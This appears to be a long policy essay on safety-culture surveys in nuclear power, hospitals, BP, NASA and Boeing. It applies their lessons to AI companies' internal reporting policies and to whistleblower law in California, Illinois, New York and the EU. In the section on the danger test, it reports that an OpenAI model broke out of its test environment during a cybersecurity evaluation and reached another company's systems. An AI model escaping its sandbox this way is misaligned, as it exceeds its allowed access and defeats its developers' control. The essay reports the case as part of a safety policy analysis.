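Safety surveys should be easier to test in hospitals because harm is common there. In *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023) estimate that 10% of hospital patients suffer an adverse event, meaning harm from their care. Many hospitals also use the same questionnaire, the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It covers topics such as staffing, handovers between shifts, and whether managers punish people for mistakes.

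Despite these advantages, the evidence is mixed. In 2010, Mardon and colleagues compared the survey with indicators of patient harm at 179 US hospitals. According to *Relationship between patient safety and accountability of nurses in Al-Zahra Gilangharb Hospital*, seven of the 15 relationships they tested were statistically significant, and better culture was associated with less harm. The effects ranged from −0.15 to −0.41, much like those in the nuclear study. But the indicators came from hospitals' administrative records, whose accuracy depends on how carefully staff code what went wrong.

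Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, found the opposite when he compared survey answers from 185 employees in two Norwegian hospital departments with a review of 272 patient records. The department with the better culture score for its own unit (3.90 against 3.62 out of 5) also had more adverse events. A comparison of two departments can't establish a general rule. The department with more adverse events may have had sicker patients, or its staff may have recorded more of what went wrong. But the comparison shows that a hospital looking only at survey scores could pick the wrong department as its model.

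By contrast, *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth* found fewer adverse outcomes where safety culture scores were higher in Brazilian maternity hospitals. The study covered only six hospitals, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

A larger sample doesn't help if the measure of harm is poor. *Nurses' perception of patient safety culture and its relationship with adverse events* covered 2,295 nurses in 32 Iranian teaching hospitals, but the same nurses rated the culture and estimated how often patients were harmed. Their two sets of answers could agree because both reflect how they feel about the hospital. *The relationships between patient safety culture and sentinel events among hospitals* instead linked survey scores in Saudi Arabia to official reports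 of serious incidents. But hospitals where staff feel safe to report tend to file more reports, so a hospital with a better culture can have more incidents on record.

### Does surveying change anything?

All these studies examine whether survey scores correlate with safety, but none tests whether carrying out a survey improves safety. The US nuclear regulator had the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) review the research on safety culture interventions. PNNL called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen a safety culture. Much of the practical experience comes from organisations such as BP, NASA and Boeing, which introduced a survey after a disaster or had one imposed on them.

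#### BP after Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel surveyed staff at all five of BP's US refineries, interviewed people, inspected the sites and read company documents.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found an open and trusting environment at Cherry Point in Washington State and, for the most part, at Carson in California, but found that BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. The explosion at Texas City could explain low trust there, but not at Toledo and Whiting. Staff at Cherry Point and Carson had heard about the explosion too, so the differences probably reflect how managers ran each site. A survey of Texas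 City alone could not have shown whether low trust there came from the explosion or from management.

BP had mostly relied instead on its rate of personal injuries, which had been improving, and executives took this as a sign that the refineries were under control. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, which come from things like corroded pipes, overpressure and failed alarms. The panel thought that the injury figures had created false confidence. It also described how reports lost detail as they moved up the company, until they showed only a total for the whole division and no results for individual refineries. BP already knew about many of the faults. Auditors kept finding the same ones because the company was much better at identifying problems than at making sure they were fixed.

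BP accepted all ten of the panel's recommendations, including an independent monitor for five years, The Independent reported. But follow-through was again weak. In October 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a fine of about $87 million, then a record, largely because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had agreed to after the explosion. Six months later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, working on a BP well, exploded and killed 11 people. The panel had looked only at refineries, so the accident was not a test of its reforms, but it does suggest that what BP learned from its refineries had not protected its drilling operations.

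#### NASA after Columbia

NASA already had survey data on its culture when it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. Two of its centres had surveyed their own culture in 2002, and both had found that leadership needed improvement. A government-wide survey in 2003 ranked NASA the best federal agency to work for.

The investigators blamed the agency's culture as much as any technical failure, and NASA hired the consultancy Behavioral Science Technology (BST) to measure and change it. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) reports that 45% of NASA's employees responded to an anonymous online survey. The survey left out contractors, although they did much of the work on the shuttle.

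NASA did well on most scales compared with 222 other organisations that had used the questionnaire. It ranked in the 98th percentile for staff's readiness to raise safety with a colleague, but in the 62nd for communication upwards to managers and the 46th for the feeling that the organisation cared about its staff. An overall average would not have shown that engineers would tell each other about a problem much more readily than they would tell the people who could delay a launch.

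Senior people also rated the organisation more highly than their staff did. On a five-point scale, executives rated management's credibility at 3.79, while employees without management duties rated it at 3.28. The 2.6% of respondents who would not name their unit gave scores that were 0.25 points lower on average and 0.41 lower on management's credibility. BST read this as a sign of fear, and suspected that other frightened employees had not replied.

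NASA adopted a three-year plan that focused on how leaders behave. Part of its early message was harsh. Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) quotes a senior official warning middle managers, "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people." The warning may have been necessary, but it was poorly suited to reassuring staff who were afraid to speak.

About six months into the work, BST repeated the survey. SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey* reports that the firm found "solid, measurable progress". This is weak evidence, because BST was measuring the success of a programme it was running. According to ISHN's *NASA's safety culture part three*, it resurveyed only the groups where the work had begun, so there was no comparison with the rest of the agency. Attention after a disaster can also raise scores for a while. BST had speculated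 that the improvements in climate after the 1986 Challenger accident never became part of the culture.

The flight record is too short to show whether anything changed. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011, and brought every crew home. But it had lost two of the first 113 missions, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 without a loss even if nothing had changed.

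#### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress then ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture and on its system for certifying aircraft on the agency's behalf. The panel drew on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of company documents.

In February 2024, a panel reviewing Boeing reported a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had written safety policies and set up a reporting system, but many employees did not understand the system or doubted that it would protect them from retaliation. The panel made 53 recommendations.

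By then Boeing had had another accident. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA capped production of the aircraft and gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan. The plan, delivered in May 2024, promised more training and simpler procedures. It also added production measures that Boeing and the FAA could both track, such as hours spent on rework and jobs still unfinished when an aircraft moved down the line.

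In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations in the months around the blowout. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with certification duties to approve an aircraft the colleague had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The next month, after reviewing Boeing's production lines, the FAA raised the company's production cap from 38 aircraft a month to 42. Boeing may well have become safer between the violations and that decision. If so, the cap deserves at least as much credit as the surveys, because it gave managers a financial reason to act on what staff had told them.

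### What transfers to AI companies

Some of these findings apply to AI companies with little change. Surveys of groups are more informative than surveys of individuals, management's commitment is worth asking about, and respondents' statements about their own virtue are close to useless. Since scores lose their predictive value over time, an AI company that changes its products and staff quickly should probably survey employees more than once a year. NASA's results also support reporting each question separately, because colleagues may talk freely about a danger that executives never hear about.

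The Future of Life Institute's benchmark of 70% agreement is harder to justify. Nuclear power has far more data, yet Morrow and colleagues said that it has no established threshold between a healthy safety culture and an unhealthy one. A company could use 70% as a target, but nobody knows whether a company scoring 75% is safe or one scoring 65% is dangerous.

AI companies have few accidents to check survey scores against. The harms that worry their staff most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, might happen once or never. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, as the shuttle's last 22 flights show. Frequent small incidents are easier to count but may not track the risk of a catastrophe. A company could be reassured by a monthly drop in offensive chatbot replies, as BP was by its injury rate, while its tests for weapons risks fell further behind.

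Nuclear researchers had too few accidents to study, so they counted warning signs instead, and AI companies could do the same. They could record how often a release goes ahead before a required test is finished, how long known security flaws stay open, and how often staff switch off or bypass a monitoring system. If teams with poor survey scores also miss more tests in the following six months, the survey is probably measuring a real difference between teams. Researchers would need to adjust for how many tests each team had already missed, because those earlier failures might have caused the poor scores.

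Researchers would have to compare teams mainly within AI companies, because there are too few companies to compare with each other. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to be about 0.25 across 63 nuclear sites but about 0.67 across nine AI companies. The strongest correlation between overall scores and plant performance in the nuclear study was 0.45. A large company might have 60 teams, which is enough for a rough test, but the result may not hold at its rivals.

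Checking a survey against safety outcomes also requires honest records. In the nuclear study, inspectors and an industry institute had been collecting the figures for years before anyone compared them with a survey. AI companies mostly keep their own counts of missed tests and bypassed controls, and a team that hides its worries from a survey can leave them out of the incident log too.

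## What happens to a concern reported inside an AI company

A missed safety test reaches a company's records only if somebody reports it. Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy for raising concerns internally. In the invented case, an engineer's manager has used last year's weapons test to clear this year's model. The two companies would handle her report differently, and at OpenAI much would depend on whether the manager broke the rules on purpose.

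### A report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary safety framework. Anthropic's unpublished internal policies cover other misconduct, including breaches of the law, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). If the RSP requires a current weapons test, the published policy covers the engineer's report.

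An Anthropic employee can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, an outside company that sells hotlines. In the version of the policy that AIWI described, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns the officer's own conduct. Both are senior executives, and the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 on whether it has a separate channel for reports about executives. Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026 and told the institute that it had added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route should help employees who are unsure, as many insiders seem to be.

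Anthropic staff can also raise safety concerns through an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting improvements, according to its transparency page.

It is less clear what the engineer would hear back. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for the independence and expertise of its investigators and for letting them exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. It gave 0 for acknowledging a report within seven days, 0 for feedback within three months and 0 for a right of appeal. The institute also scores an item 0 when it has no information, so Anthropic may do some of this without having put it in writing. (A California law separately entitles some employees to monthly updates.)

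Anthropic also revises the RSP. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The institute had criticised an earlier revision that year for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause development. Staff can only report a breach of the rules in force, so if Anthropic dropped a required test, an engineer who thought the change reckless would have to use the general forum.

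### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers two kinds of report. "Misconduct" includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's policies on AI safety. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in testing before a launch and failure to comply with its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. An AI safety concern does not have to involve a broken rule, so the policy covers dangers that Anthropic's published policy leaves out.

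If the engineer's manager knew the test was required and skipped it to save time, that is misconduct. If he thought the old result was good enough, it is probably an AI safety concern. OpenAI handles the two quite differently, but the engineer may have no way of knowing which one she is reporting.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews those involved, decides with colleagues whether a violation occurred and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, such as those involving harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may also contact that person 30 to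 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether they have suffered for speaking up.

OpenAI prefers that staff first raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can go to the Compliance team or its anonymous Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults people who know the subject and considers whether the right decision-makers have enough information. If it concludes that they do, it can leave the decision with them. Otherwise, it can take the matter to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline and doesn't promise to give reasons.

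AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the new deadlines among the main improvements on OpenAI's 2024 policy, but they appear only in the part on misconduct. There is a fair argument for treating safety concerns less formally, because whether an old test result still holds is a technical judgement, and people would discuss it less openly if every disagreement could become a disciplinary case. That argument does not explain why safety concerns have no deadline. Even a 30-day update would come too late for the engineer, whose model ships in ten days, and the policy has no provision for holding a release while Compliance investigates.

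Asking whether the right people have enough information is also a rather weak check. Silicon Valley Bank might have passed it, because the responsible staff knew about the alarming stress test when they changed the test's assumptions.

OpenAI offers no appeal in either case. AIWI points out that staff who disagree with an outcome have no stated route to the board's safety committee. Staff may go to a government authority without telling OpenAI first.

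### What anonymity can and cannot do

OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous report, and that it can ask the reporter questions through the Integrity Line without learning who they are. This prevents a search of the computer logs from identifying the engineer, but the content of her report still could. Perhaps a dozen people could have noticed the date on that test result, and her manager can probably guess which of them complained. An investigator could make guessing harder by requesting the release files for several models at once, so that nobody knows which model prompted the request.

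AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. About 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of the whistleblowers in its documented retaliation cases. The second figure is the share of retaliation cases that followed an internal report, not the chance that an internal report leads to retaliation. That share would be high even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones, because most whistleblowers report internally first. The gap between the two figures does suggest that internal reports are riskier, which makes sense because an employer is unlikely to retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. But the figures describe different groups of people, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much riskier internal reports are.

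AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It also cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by giving Compliance the coordinating role, although AIWI finds it unclear how independent Compliance is of the legal department and executives.

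### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The main evidence for these three companies is their answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys. In late 2025, Google DeepMind described the most generous terms of any company. It reported acknowledging concerns within seven days, giving updates within 30 and reaching an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, staff may escalate the matter internally or to a regulator. It also said that the team handling reports includes AI experts. In 2026 it reported no changes. If these terms apply as described, the engineer would do better under them than at OpenAI, but outsiders cannot check because the detailed policies are internal.

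Meta also keeps its policy private and summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a separate procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer may well be the executive who wants the model released, so the governance function would need enough authority to disagree.

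xAI last answered in late 2025, and its answers were much thinner. Its policy covered violations of laws and regulations but none of the other concerns on the institute's list, such as breaches of the company's own safety framework or pressure to compromise on safety. xAI allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection, and it set no deadlines. The engineer's report would count only if skipping the test was illegal.

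### How the policies score

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute rated each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards for whistleblowing systems and added some on AI safety.

| Group of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them (8 items) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
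| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checking and governing the system (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall average** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. (Z.ai skipped this part of the survey.)

The order of the top three means very little. The overall figure gives each group of items equal weight, so each of the four AI safety items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels. A plain average of the 29 items would put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all between 5.8 and 5.9.

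Some of the individual scores are also doubtful. OpenAI got 0 for two-way contact with anonymous reporters, even though its policy describes this in some detail. A 10 would have raised its average to about 5.6. OpenAI's 10 for a separate channel for reports about executives looks too high, since AIWI found no such process in the policy. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answer that staff can report to a board member. Google got 0 for acknowledging reports within a week, even though it had told the institute that it does so.

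The scores rate companies' documents and what companies say about themselves, not how they treat people who file reports. The institute judges track records separately. It said that Meta's policy scores were reasonable, but that Meta undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract term forbidding criticism of the company).

All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take, how often people who report concerns suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. All nine also scored 0 for having an outsider certify the system and for watching for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. Anthropic has committed in general terms to monitoring compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI called this a first among frontier companies but had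 no details of what Anthropic would measure.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI started its "Publish Your Policies" campaign on 30 July 2025, when OpenAI was the only frontier company with a published whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International among the campaign's backers. The campaign asks companies to publish their policies first, and then figures on how staff use the reporting system and what comes of their reports. AIWI argues that publication would not harm a company, since these policies contain no trade secrets that could help a rival.

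Anthropic published its RSP policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with one of about 13 pages the following month. The campaign may have helped, but both companies seem to have been moving already. Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to share more soon. OpenAI told AIWI that it was revising its policy when AIWI sent 13 recommendations. The new version addressed eight of them at least partly. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had still not published full policies by the institute's July 2026 report.

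No company seems to publish regular figures on reports and their outcomes, although Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its reporting channel during an outside review of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Publishing such figures is fairly common elsewhere, and the institute lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that release whistleblowing statistics every year.

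### Why more reports can be a good sign

A company that publishes how many internal reports it receives may worry that a high number will look bad. The best evidence on this comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower.

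The differences were modest. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of their study, compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly a typical company and a fairly heavy user. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

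This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The companies that used them most also tended to be more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed, so good management could explain both results. But companies with worse problems should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would push the correlation the other way, so the finding is more persuasive than it first looks. The data came from NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's hotline and has an interest in showing that hotlines work.

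Welch and Stubben (2020) explain in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that first-hand reports were more often minor complaints, such as a broken thermostat, while second-hand reports more often implicated a colleague in something serious. Second-hand reports and those with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that people often send a vague first message to find out who will respond. An AI company should therefore follow up a message like "I heard the weapons test was an old one", even if the sender never saw the file.

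The number of safety reports a company receives is more informative alongside an anonymous staff survey. Suppose a company receives 12 reports in a year, while 90 people say in its survey that they kept a concern to themselves. If each person had one concern and nobody is in both groups, only 12 of 102 concerns, or about 12%, were reported. If the company gets 40 reports the next year and 60 people say they kept quiet, the share rises to 40%. Managers are then hearing about a much larger share of their staff's concerns, although it might look alarming in a newspaper that the number of reports more than tripled.

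How managers respond to reports still matters. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on companies that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which is the usual case in practice, according to its abstract. According to the paper, a hotline can give a false impression of compliance while misconduct remains common. For AI, lawsuits are also a poor measure of success, because a dangerous model that breaks no law may not lead to any until it has done serious harm.

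### Paying staff for internal reports

A company could also pay employees who report a problem. According to IZA World of Labor, internal reports reduce fraud and help a firm avoid the fines and fall in share price that can follow a public accusation. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Ronghuo Zheng suggesting that oversized government awards can discourage staff from raising problems internally and so delay repairs. A company-paid reward would give employees a reason to speak to the company first.

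The closest thing AI companies already have to a reward for internal reports is the bug bounty, a payment to people who find a flaw in a product. Anthropic runs bounty programmes through the platform HackerOne, including some for weaknesses in the classifiers that screen its models' use. Bug bounties are easier to handle because the company can usually reproduce a flaw in an afternoon and the finder isn't accusing anyone. The engineer is accusing her manager, and whether she is right depends on a judgement about an old test.

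Deciding which reports to reward is hard. If the company pays only for confirmed violations, people who report concerns they are unsure about will get nothing, and the company will have a financial reason to find that no violation occurred. If it pays for every report, it will get many that have nothing to do with safety, such as complaints about broken thermostats. Paying for any report that leads to a correction or a written explanation seems a workable compromise, provided somebody outside the management chain decides which reports qualify. The hotline operator could make the payment so that the company never learns the reporter's name.

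The amount of the bonus is harder to set. Suppose the engineer would lose $2 million in shares if she were dismissed, and she puts the chance of that at 5%. Her expected loss is $100,000, so a $10,000 bonus covers a tenth of it. A bonus large enough to cover all of it would attract weak reports and might tempt people to let a small problem grow before reporting it. It would probably be cheaper for the company to reduce her risk by promising that anyone dismissed within a year of making a good-faith report keeps the shares they would otherwise lose, unless an independent arbitrator finds that the dismissal was unrelated to the report.

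## What the law protects and what contracts forbid

An employer can also use equity to keep former employees quiet. In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The episode persuaded many lawmakers that AI staff needed their own legal protection. The resulting laws and bills differ mainly in whether they protect employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law.

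### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit paperwork combined a non-disparagement clause with a broad duty of confidentiality. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the paperwork would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even if they relied only on public facts. The news site Vox, which broke the story on 17 May 2024, reported that they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

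The threat was effective because OpenAI staff received much of their pay as units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits. They could generally sell these units only when OpenAI organised a sale. The company's documents allowed it to cancel a leaver's units or exclude the leaver from future sales, so somebody who refused to sign could lose the units or be left unable to sell them.

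Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused. He put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. (The article is a piece of advocacy.)

OpenAI changed its position within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause was mutual.

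The law did not require this reversal, and Bullock and Arnold point out that another AI company could still propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued to find out.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, lawyers for a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC. They alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up any whistleblower award. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

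The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, and it expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule just by imposing such an agreement, even if no employee was planning to contact the SEC. That matters because, as Sayidali and colleagues report, the US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, since employees don't know they can't be enforced.

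The SEC enforces the rule. Sayidali and colleagues count a record number of cases in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy firm, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff waive whistleblower awards.

But the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI, and the rule protects only reports of possible securities law violations. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can use the rule if the company has misled investors about the danger, but it is of little help if the company has told them the truth or nothing at all.

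### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Unlike OpenAI, which promised not to enforce its non-disparagement clause, Meta went to arbitration over one. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook, left in 2017 with a severance agreement that forbade her to disparage the company. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in which she accused senior executives of misconduct and described the company's efforts to enter China. Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations.

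Meta took the dispute to private arbitration. Within days of publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks, pending a full hearing. He did not rule on whether the book was true. He had no power over the publisher, which kept selling the book, and the publicity probably helped sales.

Wynn-Williams still testified to a US Senate subcommittee that April. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had not had to pay anything under the agreement.

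The case is relevant to Meta's AI staff, even though the book is not mainly about AI and Wynn-Williams left years before Meta became a frontier AI company. It showed them that the company would enforce such a clause nearly eight years after someone signed it. It also shows the limits of whistleblower laws, most of which protect reports to the authorities rather than public disclosures such as a memoir.

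### Lawbreaking or danger

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. A smaller number also protect people who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Only these broader laws would protect the invented engineer who found the outdated weapons test.

If she reports the matter to a government agency, the lawbreaking test requires her to have a reasonable belief that the company has violated a law. She has one if a statute obliges the company to follow its own published safety framework and the framework requires a current test. Without such a statute, she is reporting a broken promise, and the company may be free to dismiss her. It may also be free to do so if executives delete the requirement a week before the release.

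The danger test usually requires a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase long used in federal law to protect government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a US appeals court explained that applying the test means considering how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had lost her job after telling a newspaper that short staffing was endangering the public. She was reinstated in 2011.

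The engineer's concern is strong on two of these points, because the release is ten days away and a biological weapon could kill a great many people. But she can't say how likely the harm is, because the company hasn't run the test that would show this. She has a specific reason for alarm if last year's weaker model came close to the danger threshold, but a court might call her fear speculative if that model scored near zero.

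The danger test therefore protects someone who has seen a bad result better than someone who has noticed that a result is missing. A good statute needs both tests because the lawbreaking test has the opposite weakness. A company might run every required safety test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, without breaking any rule.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a real case from the summer of 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and told a government body.

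### California's SB 53

Most people who build frontier models work in California. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some reports of danger at AI companies, but only in narrow circumstances.

The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

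An earlier draft of the law set the threshold for human harm at 100 people. LawAI criticised that draft using the hypothetical example of a model that gives terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. The danger test in the final law would probably still not cover an employee who reported such a model, because its list does not include conventional explosives.

SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53 itself, and this protection may prove more useful. The law requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. If the published framework requires a current weapons test, skipping the test is probably a breach of state law, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The engineer can then report a violation without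 having to show that the model is dangerous.

Companies write these frameworks themselves, which is a weakness. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so violating its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily break the law.

SB 53's own protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who checks release files probably qualifies, but a product engineer who overhears that the team skipped the test probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. The product engineer still has some protection because section 1102.5 covers any employee who reports a violation of any law, which now includes SB 53.

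Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must also send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action the company has taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except where a report accuses them.

A covered employee can instead report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but the law does not protect reports to the press. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of covered employees' reports, which should give outsiders a first official count.

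If the company dismisses the engineer, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The order of proof matters because employers rarely put retaliation in writing. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 might not have helped her, since child-safety concerns are unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

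An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. A court can also grant a temporary injunction, which might restore her job while the case continues. SB 53 sets no scale of compensation for lost pay or shares, and nothing in its whistleblower section would delay the model's release.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois and New York have a broader danger test than California, and they apply it to every industry. Illinois's Whistleblower Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as quoted by LawAI. Unlike California's test, it has no 50-person threshold and doesn't list how the harm must occur, so a report about conventional explosives could qualify. Staff can also report breaches of Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, under the act, because it covers reports of lawbreaking.

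New York's Labor Law has a similar test and also covers former employees and independent contractors. A worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. The engineer could probably rely on the second exception, since her supervisor approved the old result.

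New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, adds little direct protection for whistleblowers. Legislators removed a section on them before passing the bill in June 2025. The act does require developers to manage severe risks and report safety incidents, and staff will be able to report breaches once those duties take effect in January 2027.

A Utah bill, HB 286, would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

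### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who report lawbreaking, which it defines broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer in Paris could therefore argue that releasing a model without an up-to-date test of whether it could help someone build weapons is a breach, even if the company had deleted that test from its own safety framework.

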